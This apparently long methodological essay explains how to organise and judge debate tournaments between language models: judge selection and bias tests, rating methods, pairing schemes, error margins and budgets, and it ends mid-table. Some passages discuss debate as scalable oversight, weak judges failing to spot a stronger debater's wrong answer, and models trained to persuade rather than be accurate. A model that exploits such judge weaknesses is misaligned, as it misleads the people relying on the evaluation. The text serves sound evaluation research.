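Auto-Arena chooses judges by their ranking, and the ranking depends on the judges' preferences. If most judges wrote confident, heavily structured answers and preferred such answers when judging, other models with that style would win more debates, rise in the ranking and become judges too. Excluding the contestants' families from judging doesn't prevent this, because models from different companies can share a style.

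Starting from MMLU scores doesn't avoid the problem either, because a model that had memorised MMLU questions could become a judge early on and influence the results used to choose the next committee.

The circularity probably did little harm among nine models, since most eligible models became judges anyway. It would matter more in a tournament with fifty models, where five judges would be a small minority. PRD, an earlier scheme that Zhao and colleagues cite, gives stronger reviewers more weight in the vote. This creates a similar problem if the same votes determine which reviewers count as strong.

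Another problem is that the committee changes with the ranking, so two contestants with equal records may have faced judges with quite different standards. An organiser can avoid both problems by using evidence from outside the tournament to choose a committee at the start, and keeping that committee for every debate except where a family exclusion applies. Recalculating the ranking without each judge in turn then shows whether any one of them had too much influence.

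### What the judges look for

Auto-Arena's judges have to choose the assistant that follows instructions and answers questions better, based on factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, and accuracy". Their instructions don't mention the quality of a contestant's criticisms or questions. A judge that follows them literally credits only a contestant's three answers, not its two criticisms and two questions.

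Criticism can still help a contestant indirectly by alerting judges to an opponent's mistake, and a hard question helps if the opponent gets it wrong. But a contestant gets no credit for finding an error the judges had already noticed, or for asking a good question that its opponent answers well. This weakens the claim that the debates measure strategy and criticism, not just answering.

The contestants' prompt also adds depth and creativity to the judges' criteria of helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A contestant might therefore use part of its 300 words to be creative and lose to a plainer answer because the judges weren't asked to consider creativity.

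The rules on length conflict too. Judges must ignore length, but they must also pick the shorter answer when two contestants perform equally well. They may also call a tie, though a judge that always picked the shorter answer in such cases would never need to. The easiest fix is to drop the preference for shorter answers, since the word limits already stop contestants from winning by sheer length.

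It would be better to instruct judges to give separate verdicts on the answers, the criticisms and the questions, then an overall verdict with stated weights, so that the organiser could see why a model won. Letting judges work through disputed steps before voting would also help. In Auto-Arena, judges' first verdicts averaged 178 tokens, or about 130 words, on a debate and instructions totalling more than 5,000 tokens, which is enough to give an impression but too short to check an integral.

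Judges get some help with correctness in maths, coding and reasoning, where the best-performing judge writes a reference answer. But Zhao and colleagues describe this only in general terms and don't mention reference answers for follow-up questions, which prompt four of the six answers in a debate. When Claude 3 Haiku asked about BANANA, a judge without a reference answer would have had to work out the answer itself.

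The reference answer can also be wrong, particularly when the strongest model is a contestant and a weaker one has to write it. A safer method is to collect the follow-up questions after the debate and have two outside models answer each one independently. The judges receive the answer if both models agree on it, and otherwise should be told that the correct answer is uncertain. This adds eight short requests to a debate.

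### The same topic from both sides

Contestants in Auto-Arena may agree from the start, which makes it hard to tell whether judges chose the more truthful model or the more persuasive one. This is easier to study when sides are assigned, because the organiser controls which side each model defends.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024), nine models argued about 25 set topics, such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated every topic twice, swapping roles the second time, and a model won a topic only if it won both debates. GPT-4 was the only judge, although it was also a contestant. The final ranking differed from Chatbot Arena's on only about 3 of the 36 pairs of models.

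Roles had a very large effect on individual debates. Moniri and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself, so neither side had an advantage in ability. The copies debated each topic twice, swapping roles. If the judge had picked winners at random, the same copy would have won both debates on about half of the topics. For every model, this happened on at most 5 of the 25. On the others, either GPT-4 called a debate a draw or the same role won both times. A role combined one side of the argument with a place in the speaking order, so we can't tell from the results which of the two mattered.

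Debates between different models had the same problem when the models were close in strength. Llama 2 70B won two topics against Mixtral 8x7B and lost one, leaving 22 of the 25 without a winner. Running each topic only once would mostly have measured which model got the better role.

GPT-4's verdicts don't seem to have been unusual. Three student volunteers each judged the same 50 debates between two sizes of Llama 2, and they agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 as the judge for one contestant's matches, the overall winner changed in only one of that contestant's eight pairings.

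However, people and models can both prefer arguments that merely sound good. When GPT-4 had to name the main reason for each verdict, it named clarity and coherence most often, ahead of factuality. Moniri and colleagues accept that a contestant may win by convincing a weak judge that it is factual, but argue that people want an everyday chatbot to be persuasive. This seems right for drafting a speech but wrong for answering a medical question, and they acknowledge that their method is less suitable where facts matter more.

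Lech Mazur's debate benchmark, which appeared on GitHub in 2026, also swaps sides but uses three judges. If judges are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. As with Auto-Arena's committee, the gain is smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### Exam questions turned into debates

Questions with known answers help test whether judges favour the truth. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, turned 50 questions from MMLU-Pro into debates. They removed the multiple-choice options and gave one model the official answer to defend. They told the other model only that this answer had been rejected, and it had to propose and defend an alternative.

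The judge, GPT-4o, saw the debate but not the official answer. After at least two rounds, it could name a winner or ask for another round. If it hadn't decided after five rounds, the defender of the official answer won. Eleven models took part, and every pair debated each question twice, switching roles the second time, for a total of 5,500 debates.

DeepSeek V3 came first with 759 wins out of 1,000, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 718. The debate ranking was close to the ranking by ordinary exam accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.89. GPT-4o did not obviously favour itself, since it came third in the exam but fifth in the debates it judged.

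Cao and Zhao point out that Mistral 7B, a weak model, won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 even when defending the correct answer. They take this as a sign that the method can distinguish strong models from weak ones. It also means GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek V3's wrong answer about nine times out of ten.

Other results in the same study show how little the correct answer helped. They involve Llama 3.1 8B and a copy that Cao and Zhao fine-tuned on the test questions:

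| Debaters | Correct answer won when the first model defended it | Correct answer won when the second model defended it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 88% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned Llama and DeepSeek V3 | 26% | 94% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned Llama and original Llama | 48% | 56% | 52% |

Each average covers 100 debates and has a standard error of about 5 points. When the debaters were about equally strong, the correct answer won 52% of the time, barely above chance, even though undecided debates counted as wins for it. When one debater was much stronger, it usually won whether or not it was right. A few official answers may be wrong, but surely too few to explain these results.

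The judge's instructions contributed to this. GPT-4o had to decide which side was more convincing and didn't need to work out the correct answer itself. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a judge that solves the problem before deciding which debater was right.

Cao and Zhao argue that persuasive language becomes less effective as questions get harder, because a debater then needs substance. The opposite also seems possible, since a judge that can't solve a hard question is less likely to spot a false step. Their figures don't separate hard questions from easy ones.

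The ranking was still sensible because better models also argue better. The risk of a misleading ranking is greatest when two models have similar knowledge but one is more persuasive, perhaps because its developer trained it to win debates. A tournament that rewards persuasion would then rank the wrong model first for anyone who cares mainly about accuracy.

### A test with memorised answers

Cao and Zhao fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions to see whether contamination would help it in debates. Its exam accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but the fine-tuned model won only 46% of its debates against the original. Its win rate against DeepSeek V3 went from 17% to 16%.

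These results are too weak to support Cao and Zhao's conclusion that the fine-tuned model performed worse in debate. With 100 debates, a win rate of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 56%, and the drop from 17% to 16% is a single debate. The biggest change was in the debates where the model attacked DeepSeek V3's correct answers, but its wins there fell only from six out of 50 to three. The experiment does show that a 32-point gain in the exam brought no large gain in debate.

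The format protects well against contamination. One debater receives the official answer, so having memorised it is no advantage. The other has to argue against it, so a memorised answer is useless or even a distraction. However, the debates don't test whether a model could have found the answer itself. Auto-Arena's contestants have to find their own answers, so they are more exposed to contamination on the seed question, but their debates also show more of what a user would want to know.

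### Can weak judges rank strong debaters?

Cao and Zhao also held seven tournaments with the same four debaters but a different judge each time. Six of the judges ranked the debaters in the same order as in the exam. The judges differed mainly in how clearly they separated the debaters. GPT-4o mini gave the best debater 233 wins out of 300 and the worst 61, while Llama 3.1 8B gave them 167 and 127. A weak judge may therefore need many more debates than a stronger one to separate two debaters.

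The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, kept failing to give its verdict in the required format. The software counted each failure as a win for the defender of the official answer, so all four debaters finished with between 149 and 151 wins. A default like this can hide a judge that isn't working, so an organiser should count unreadable verdicts and ask the judge again.

Cao and Zhao suggest that weak judges could one day assess superintelligent models in the same way. Their evidence is that weak judges agreed about which of four very unequal debaters was more convincing. This does not show that a weak judge can tell when a much stronger debater is wrong.

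Studies of debate as a way to supervise AI systems usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge and may be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of a small Llama 3 model argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

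In Arnesen and colleagues' study, training debaters to win also helped the judge reach the right answer. But the judge could see which quotations from the story were genuine, and each debater could point out when the other misused one. The researchers also had to fine-tune the judge on earlier verdicts, mostly because the standard GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident and agreed with a consultant arguing unopposed 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

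Later results conflict. Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy in 16 set-ups using GPT-5 and Qwen. Judges were less accurate after a debate than after consultancy in 11 set-ups, equally accurate in 4 and more accurate in 1. Debate also made it harder for judges to notice when both sides were wrong. This matters in a peer-debate tournament, where two contestants may give the same wrong answer to the seed question and then argue about something else.

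*When does debate help a weak judge*, by contrast, reports that debate beat consultancy in code, logic and maths if the judge was capable enough. For example, debate helped when Claude Opus 4.6 debated with Opus 4.5 as the judge, but not when Qwen3.5-35B debated with the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge in code and maths. Some of the judges that gained nothing summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it. Others were already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones.

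The difference in judges could explain part of the conflict, though the studies also used different tasks and formats. That possibility is a reason to read a sample of each judge's explanations before trusting its votes in a tournament. A judge that writes "B raised several valid concerns" without saying whether they are correct probably isn't checking them. Auto-Arena's verdicts are short, which leaves judges little space to explain whether a concern is correct.

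### People as judges

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence uses only human judges in FlagEval-Debate. According to Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024), the platform holds debates in English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean. Experienced debaters review the models' logic, depth and expression, and members of the public vote. The institute uses both because it found that public votes alone could bias the results.

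Thirteen models had taken part by November 2024. The institute reported that a few hundred matches were enough to reveal clear differences between some of them, but it kept the models anonymous and held back its detailed findings until more experts had reviewed the debates. Its claim that debates separate models faster than ordinary side-by-side comparisons is therefore hard to assess.

Someone should read the transcripts, because in early debates one model argued for both sides in the same speech and others agreed with opponents they were supposed to oppose. The organisers mostly fixed these faults by changing the prompts and the input format. They also let companies tune their own models for the contest, and five of the thirteen entries came from companies that did so. The results therefore depend partly on how much work each company put into tuning, and an organiser should either forbid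 tuning or report it.

Human judges also notice polished presentation. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts, and five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on convincingness, evidence or originality. The raters could evidently tell presentation from substance when they had to score them separately, which is another reason to ask judges for more than an overall verdict.

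The raters' opinions also tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner. Good arguments may have persuaded them, but they might also have started to believe a debater because they found it impressive. Replacing model judges with people doesn't by itself remove the problem of persuasion.

### Measuring a judge's biases

A judge may be biased even when it is told to be impartial, as in Auto-Arena. The organiser can measure a bias by changing one feature of a transcript, asking the same judge again, and counting how often the verdict changes.

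Position bias is the easiest to test for. Suppose a judge decides on merit 80% of the time and otherwise picks whichever contestant is called A. If the organiser swaps the two labels throughout the transcript, the verdict switches from one contestant to the other in up to 20% of debates. Judges also vary a little from one reading to the next, so having them judge some unchanged transcripts twice provides a baseline for comparison. Swapping labels doesn't change who spoke first, so testing the effect of speaking order requires a second debate with the order reversed.

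To test whether a judge favours longer answers, the organiser can pad one contestant's answers with harmless repetition, or cut repetition from them, and see whether the verdict changes. Checking whether longer answers win more often isn't enough, since better models may include more points in their answers. Word limits reduce the problem but don't remove it if one contestant uses its full allowance and the other uses half.

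A judge may also favour models from its own family, much as the models in the study by Xu and colleagues favoured their own translations. The seven debate tournaments by Cao and Zhao show no clear sign of this bias. As a judge, Mistral Large gave itself 209 wins, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B gave it between 202 and 233. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a debate judge has criticisms to consider as well as a style to recognise. Excluding judges from the contestants' families is still a sensible and easy precaution.

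The effect of a confident tone on the judge is harder to isolate, but it matters more in a format where contestants are invited to criticise one another. The organiser can write two versions of a criticism known to be false, one blunt and one hedged with phrases such as "this may be a mistake". If the blunt version wins more votes, the judge is rewarding confidence. A similar test is worth running on quotations, because model judges sometimes believe invented ones even after a warning.

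About 200 transcripts are enough for a first estimate. If changing the label alters 10% of the verdicts, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. These tests should use debates between closely matched contestants, because a moderately biased judge will still pick the right winner when one model is far better.

### Letting every contestant vote

Peer ranking uses all the contestants as judges instead of a selected committee. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models answered the same questions without debating. Each then ranked all six answers, including its own, with the names removed and the order shuffled. A voting rule combined the six rankings into one.

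The rule they prefer, called Kemeny-Young, picks the order that contradicts the judges' rankings on the fewest pairs. Suppose that models A, B and C each rank themselves first:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | C |
| B | B | A | C |
| C | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges put A above B, two put A above C, and two put B above C. The order A, B, C therefore contradicts three of the nine pairwise opinions, fewer than any other order. Every judge favoured itself, but the other two could outvote it.

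Gao and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Models' rankings of their own answers agreed poorly with human preferences, but including them made the combined ranking only slightly worse. On one set of general questions, the average correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was between 0.02 and 0.31 for individual judges and 0.37 when their rankings were combined with the Kemeny-Young method.

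These correlations are low partly because they compare the ranking on each question with an overall human ranking, and even a perfect judge wouldn't rank the models in the same order on every question. Still, the gain over the best individual judge was modest, and the correlation varied greatly with the question and the voting rule. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, gave a correlation of −0.15, worse than any single judge.

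Peer ranking avoids the circular choice of judges because no model has to qualify as a judge. But the six models were three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models, so each family had the same number of votes. With five models from one family and one from another, the larger family could outvote the smaller on every pair, and no voting rule would show that this was favouritism. Gao and colleagues also found that agreement with people was strongest in areas such as maths and weaker in creative writing, where good judges matter most.

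The method could work for debates if every model not involved in a debate voted on it. A fifteen-model tournament would then need thirteen verdicts per debate, compared with the ten Auto-Arena collects over both rounds. An organiser would probably do better to spend the money on fewer, stronger judges and occasionally check them against a vote of all the models.

### A checklist for the organiser

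Candidate judges can sit a test before the tournament begins. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, in *Debatable Intelligence*, compare model judges with people on more than 600 debate speeches. Tiwari, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *DebateBench*, supply 256 speeches from 32 debates at prestigious human tournaments, with the official scores and rankings. Human speeches differ from Auto-Arena's short exchanges, but a model that can't follow them is a poor choice of judge. Once the tournament starts, four precautions cover most of the problems above:

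- Swap the roles. Have each pair debate every question twice, with the speaking order reversed and, if there are assigned sides, the sides reversed too. Show each transcript to the judges under both sets of labels, and count a verdict that depends on the labels as a tie.
- Hide the names. Besides calling the contestants A and B, remove any sentence in which a model names itself or its developer. Judges may still recognise a familiar style, so keep the family exclusions as well.
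- Verify whatever can be verified before the judges vote. Run the code, redo the calculations and compare quotations with their sources, then attach the results to the transcript. This should include the follow-up questions.
- Have people judge a random sample, drawn from many pairs of contestants. They should check facts and vote before they see the committee's verdict. With 100 debates and agreement of around 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Debates that the committee decided by a single vote deserve a separate sample, because they are the likeliest to be wrong.

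## Pairing contestants, computing ratings and setting a budget

After the judging, the organiser must turn hundreds of verdicts into a ranking. Counting wins is fair only if every model has faced the same opponents, because winning 60% of debates against strong models takes more ability than winning 60% against weak ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives this as a reason Chatbot Arena uses Bradley-Terry ratings, which correct for opponents' strength.

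### From verdicts to ratings

Most tournaments put Bradley-Terry ratings on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If models A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the chance that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. Only the gap between ratings matters, so the organiser can fix one rating arbitrarily. In The Token Games, Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5's rating to 1000. A computer then adjusts the other ratings until the formula makes the actual results as likely as possible.

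The formula also predicts the results of debates that never took place. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, A is about 120 points ahead. If B does the same against C, the gaps add up to 240 points, and A should beat C 80% of the time. This lets an organiser skip some pairings, as long as the prediction holds.

The older way of computing Elo ratings updates both models' ratings after every contest, so the order of the results matters. Suppose two models start at 1000 and each result can move a rating by up to 32 points. A model that wins and then loses ends on 998.5, but it ends on 1001.5 if the order is reversed. Fitting all the results at once avoids this problem.

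Ratings also depend on what counts as one result. A model that wins 60% of single debates is 70 points ahead of its opponent. If the organiser counts each set of 40 debates as one match, the same model wins about 90% of matches and leads by about 380 points. Henniger and Poesia rate whole duels of 14 rounds, so the 301-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can't be compared with a gap based on single debates.

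A model that wins every debate has no finite rating, for the same reason that a problem nobody solves has no finite difficulty in the Rasch model. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data analysis, uses a regularised fit to keep extreme ratings within bounds. The fit also includes a term for users' preference for one position on the screen. A debate organiser could add a similar term for the effect of speaking first.

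### What a draw is worth

The usual method counts a draw as half a win for each side, which treats it as evidence that the two models are equally good. Suppose model A wins 12 of 40 debates against model B, loses 4 and draws 24. With draws as half-wins, A scores 60% and leads by 70 rating points. If we exclude the draws, A scores 75% and leads by 191 points.

*Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) defends the idea behind the usual method with the example of a player who leads another by 15 wins to 4. The lead looks less impressive if many draws came before each win, since most of the time neither player could beat the other.

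Votes on chatbots don't fit well with the idea that a draw shows two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% of contests were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results by 0.5% to 3%, even though those results included draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a draw was.

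Draws can also distort the top of a ranking. Glickman (2025) points out in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that strong chess players draw more often than weak ones, which can make ratings that count a draw as half a win unreliable. Two strong language models may likewise draw often if both answer everything correctly.

A debate contains six answers, so a single easy question should matter less than it does in a Chatbot Arena vote. Counting a draw as half a win is a reasonable default, but the organiser should also compute the ratings with draws excluded. If two models swap places between the two rankings, the tournament hasn't shown which is better.

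### How many debates a claim needs

Auto-Arena holds 40 debates for each pair of models. If model A has a 60% chance of winning each debate, the standard error of its measured win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or 7.7 percentage points. Its measured win rate would therefore fall between 45% and 75% about 95% of the time. The weaker model would win more debates than A about 7% of the time, and the two would tie about 6% of the time.

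Cutting the margin of error to 10 percentage points takes 92 debates, and cutting it to 5 takes 369. After 40 debates, A's 70-point rating lead has a margin of error of about 110 points, which is too wide to show that A is better.

Fortunately, the ratings use more than the debates between A and B. If both have also debated C, those results help to place them. In a round-robin, where every model meets every other, the standard error of the gap between two evenly matched models is about

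491 / √(number of models × debates per pair).

With nine models and 40 debates per pair, the standard error of the difference between two models' ratings is 26 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 51 points. This assumes that the debates are independent and the models are close in strength. A debate between models 400 points apart provides only a third as much information as one between equals, because the result is largely predictable.

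### Who should meet whom

Zhao and colleagues use Swiss pairing, a method from chess tournaments, instead of a full round-robin. Each model meets only a few opponents, chosen for their similar ratings so far, and never meets the same one twice. With n models, each meets log₂ n opponents, rounded up. For nine models that is four opponents each, so there are 9 × 4/2 = 18 pairings instead of 36.

| Schedule for nine models | Pairings | Debates per pairing | Total debates | Margin on a rating gap |
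|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 51 points |
| Swiss | 18 | 40 | 720 | about 78 points |
| Shorter round-robin | 36 | 20 | 720 | 72 points |

The organiser can also halve the cost without Swiss pairing, by letting every pair meet but holding half as many debates for each, as the last row shows. If the models are close in strength, this gives slightly better ratings than Swiss pairing for the same money, and it tests every pairing directly. The ranking is also easier to explain, because when every pair holds the same number of debates, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of total wins, counting each draw as half a win.

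Swiss pairing is more useful when the models differ widely in ability, because it avoids debates whose winner is easy to predict. It also helps when there are many models. With fifty models, pairing each one with every other would take 1,225 pairings, while a Swiss tournament takes only 150.

*PsychePass* (2026), which compares language models as therapists, reports that four Swiss rounds gave rankings highly consistent with a full round-robin at about half the cost. But a Swiss tournament is better at finding the best and worst models than at ordering the rest. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) notes that if eight players meet over three rounds and the stronger one always wins, the first and last places are always right but the middle ones may not be. One player finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none. Forty debates per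 pairing would help to separate the tied players, since the size of each victory also counts.

No ratings exist before the first round, so Auto-Arena instead pairs models with similar MMLU scores. A model that has memorised MMLU questions will start among opponents that are too strong for it, and scores near the maximum hardly separate the leading models. Later results can correct a bad start, but each model has only four opponents, so one mismatch wastes a quarter of its debates.

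*SABER-Math* (2026) used Swiss pairing to rank mathematical documents, with the first round drawn at random. In simulations reported in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), splitting the budget equally between random and Swiss pairings worked best on average. Random pairings also connect models that Swiss rounds would keep apart.

The ban on rematches can leave some models without an opponent in later rounds, as it did in *SABER-Math*. *HumorRank* (2026), a tournament for jokes written by models, instead matches models of similar strength, giving priority to pairs that have met least. It uses temporary scores to choose opponents, then computes the final ratings from all the results.

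### Adding a model later

Repeating the whole tournament for each new model would be wasteful, so Auto-Arena has the new model debate a few opponents near its own level. When Zhao and colleagues added Llama 3 70B to their nine models this way, it debated four opponents.

The new model's MMLU score was closest to that of Qwen 1.5, so it met Qwen first and won. That win put its rating above GPT-4 Turbo's. It then lost to GPT-4 Turbo, met Command R+ and Claude 3 Haiku, and settled in second place. Adding six models in this way took 24 pairings, so the fifteen-model ranking used about 42 pairings instead of the full 105.

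The early jump shows how much the method depends on the first opponent. If Llama 3 had beaten Qwen only because its style suited that match-up, it would still have met GPT-4 Turbo next, and four opponents might have been too few to correct its rating. Even if the opponents' ratings were exactly right, Llama 3's rating would have a margin of error of about 54 points after 160 debates.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a similar shortcut with 20 models, which answered set instructions instead of debating. The resulting rankings agreed with human rankings almost exactly as well as those from a full round-robin. This supports the shortcut for the ranking as a whole, but an individual newcomer could still be misplaced. The organiser should give it at least one opponent from further up or down the table and then refit everyone's ratings,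 because the newcomer's results are also evidence of its opponents' strength.

### Margins from resampling

The formulas above are useful for planning, but the actual margins of error should come from the results, usually through the bootstrap. From a tournament of 720 debates, a computer draws 720 at random, allowing repeats, and refits the ratings. It does this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a model's refitted ratings is its 95% interval.

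Henniger and Poesia used 1,000 resamples. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stayed first and second in 97% of them, but the same three models filled the top three places in only 61%. Such percentages are often easier to interpret than the intervals, which here measure each model's distance from Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's rating is fixed, so its interval has no width. To compare two other models, the organiser should compute the gap between them in every resample instead of checking whether their intervals overlap.

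The bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow if it treats related debates as independent. Auto-Arena appears to give every pair the same 40 seed questions, so a model that knows one question unusually well has an advantage against all four opponents. If a model's results on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, its 160 debates provide only as much information as 160/(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 100 independent ones.

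The remedy is to resample whole questions, keeping all the debates on each question together. Writing new questions for every pair is better still, though someone then has to check more of them. Both contestants in a debate face the same seed question, so fairness doesn't require other pairs to use it, and the questions cost almost nothing to generate.

Even a very large sample of votes can leave the top places undecided. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. In both of those votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. On MT-Bench, which uses carefully chosen questions and expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

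This is a worst-case test, since accidental loss would almost never remove exactly the two most damaging votes. It mostly shows that the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied. But it is quick to run and identifies the results that matter most. An organiser should read the transcripts of those debates before announcing a winner.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

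A single ranking cannot describe a cycle in which model A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each of these favourites wins 80% of the time. Each model wins half its contests overall, so all three get the same Bradley-Terry rating, and the ratings wrongly predict an even contest for every pair.

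Many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, arise by chance. If three models are equally good and chance decides each pairing, they form a cycle a quarter of the time. Ten models make 120 groups of three, so a close tournament will probably contain several cycles. A cycle deserves attention only if each of its three wins is larger than its margin of error.

Judges can also cause cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes inconsistent preferences of this kind as frequent in language models. Xu and colleagues measured how often three models formed a cycle on a single instruction. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4% of instructions when the models' abilities were well spread out and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23%, regardless of the gaps in ability. Cycles were more common when judges favoured one position or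 were allowed to declare ties.

Most of these cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the instructions. The overall win rates of the 20 models contained no cycles, provided the judge had seen each pair of answers in both orders. A smaller inconsistency remained. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time.

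Debates might produce more real cycles than separate answers do, because the contestants respond to each other. One model could be good at exposing another's typical mistakes but easily misled by a third model's confident criticism. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) test reworded versions of each prompt and remove inconsistent comparisons before computing the ranking. That makes sense if the judge is unreliable, but it calls for care with debates because it could also remove real cycles.

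Bradley-Terry ratings can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A wins most of its debates against each rival, but B gets the higher rating because it wins 70% of its debates overall and A wins only 55%. An organiser has to decide whether the best model is the one that beats every rival more often than not or the one that wins most often overall.

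Khalaf and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, a method that finds a mixture of models that no single model beats on average. In the three-way cycle, each model gets a one-third share. A model that beats all the others gets the whole share, so A would win in the second example. The method produces a top group instead of a full ranking, and adding a copy of an existing model doesn't affect the others.

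However, the top group can depend on who writes the prompts. On data from LMArena, the standard method chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Khalaf and colleagues optimized for the worst-case result across prompt languages, they got a mixture of four models. For most tournaments, publishing the table of head-to-head results beside the ratings and pointing out any pair whose result differs clearly from the rating-based prediction is enough.

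### Where the money goes

Auto-Arena's nine-model tournament cost about $45 at 2024 prices, or $5 per model. It had 18 pairings of 40 debates each, so each debate cost about $0.06. This is well below the $0.22 per debate estimated at GPT-4o's prices, because many of the contestants and judges were cheaper models.

About 70% of that $0.22 pays for judging, because five judges each read the whole debate twice. The discussion round accounts for 37% of the total, so dropping it would save more than the contestants cost.

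The Token Games uses no judges, but its 18-model tournament still cost $2,348, or about $2.56 per duel, mainly because newer models reason at length. They wrote about 10,000 tokens per request on average, while an Auto-Arena contestant wrote about 1,330 in an entire debate. For the same number of duels, GPT-5.4 cost $401 and Grok 4 Fast cost $1.67.

In a debate tournament with current models, the contestants could therefore cost as much as the judges. Limiting the contestants' private reasoning may save more money than using fewer judges, but it also changes what the tournament measures, so each contestant's limit should appear beside its rating.

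### A plan for ten models

Ten models make only 45 pairs, so every model can debate every other. The organiser writes eight new seed questions for each pair, one in each of Auto-Arena's categories, and the pair debates each question twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time. This takes 720 debates, as many as Auto-Arena's 18 pairings take.

The organiser then chooses the four neighbouring pairs whose order matters most, such as first and second place, and gives each pair 80 more debates on 40 new questions. The organiser should fix these numbers in advance, because stopping as soon as one model seems clearly ahead would let too many models win through lucky runs.

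Five judges from outside the tournament each read every debate twice, once under each set of labels, without discussing it with each other. This gives ten verdicts per debate.

| Stage | Pairings | Debates per pairing | Total debates | Judge calls | Margin on a rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets | 45 | 16 | 720 | 7,200 | 76 points |
| Extra debates for close neighbours | 4 | 80 | 320 | 3,200 | 54 points |
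| Total | | | 1,040 | 10,400 | |

The second margin applies only to the four chosen pairs and uses the results of both stages. Both margins are slightly too narrow because each question appears in two debates. If those two results have a correlation of 0.3, the margins grow to about 87 and 62 points, which correspond to win rates of 62% and 59%. Lopsided pairings would widen them a little more. The final margins should come from a bootstrap that resamples questions within each pair.

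Each debate needs nine turns from the contestants and ten verdicts, which comes to about 19,800 requests across all debates. At the average of 10.6 cents per request in The Token Games, these would cost about $2,100. Having two outside models answer the follow-up questions in maths, coding and reasoning would add about $330. These estimates are probably high, since many debate turns need less reasoning than a hard puzzle. At GPT-4o's 2024 prices, with answers as short as Auto-Arena's, the same debates and verdicts would cost about $220.

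If the top two models finish 30 points apart, the organiser should call it a tie. A 30-point lead means winning 54% of debates, and confirming it would take more than 400 extra debates between those two models.

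## Testing whether the ranking means what it claims

Narrow margins of error mean that a second tournament would probably produce much the same ranking, but not that the top models are better at anything people want from a chatbot. A tournament that rewarded sheer confidence would also give stable ratings if it held enough debates.

Evidence that a ranking is valid has to come from outside the tournament. For Auto-Arena, Zhao and colleagues compared the ranking with human votes, searched the web for copied questions, and ran two small studies of whether the examiner's questions resemble real ones. The comparison with human votes is the most prominent of these checks and the easiest to overrate.

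### Agreement with human votes

Zhao and colleagues compared Auto-Arena's ranking with Chatbot Arena's English-only ranking, then removed parts of the design to see whether the agreement fell. In one version, the judges saw only the two contestants' answers to the seed question. In another, they read the whole debate but voted without discussing it. Zhao and colleagues also ran a separate tournament in Chinese with eleven models, and compared the rankings of the seven that also appeared in Chatbot Arena's Chinese ranking.

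| Version | Models compared | ρ | Sum of squared rank differences |
|---|---|---|---|
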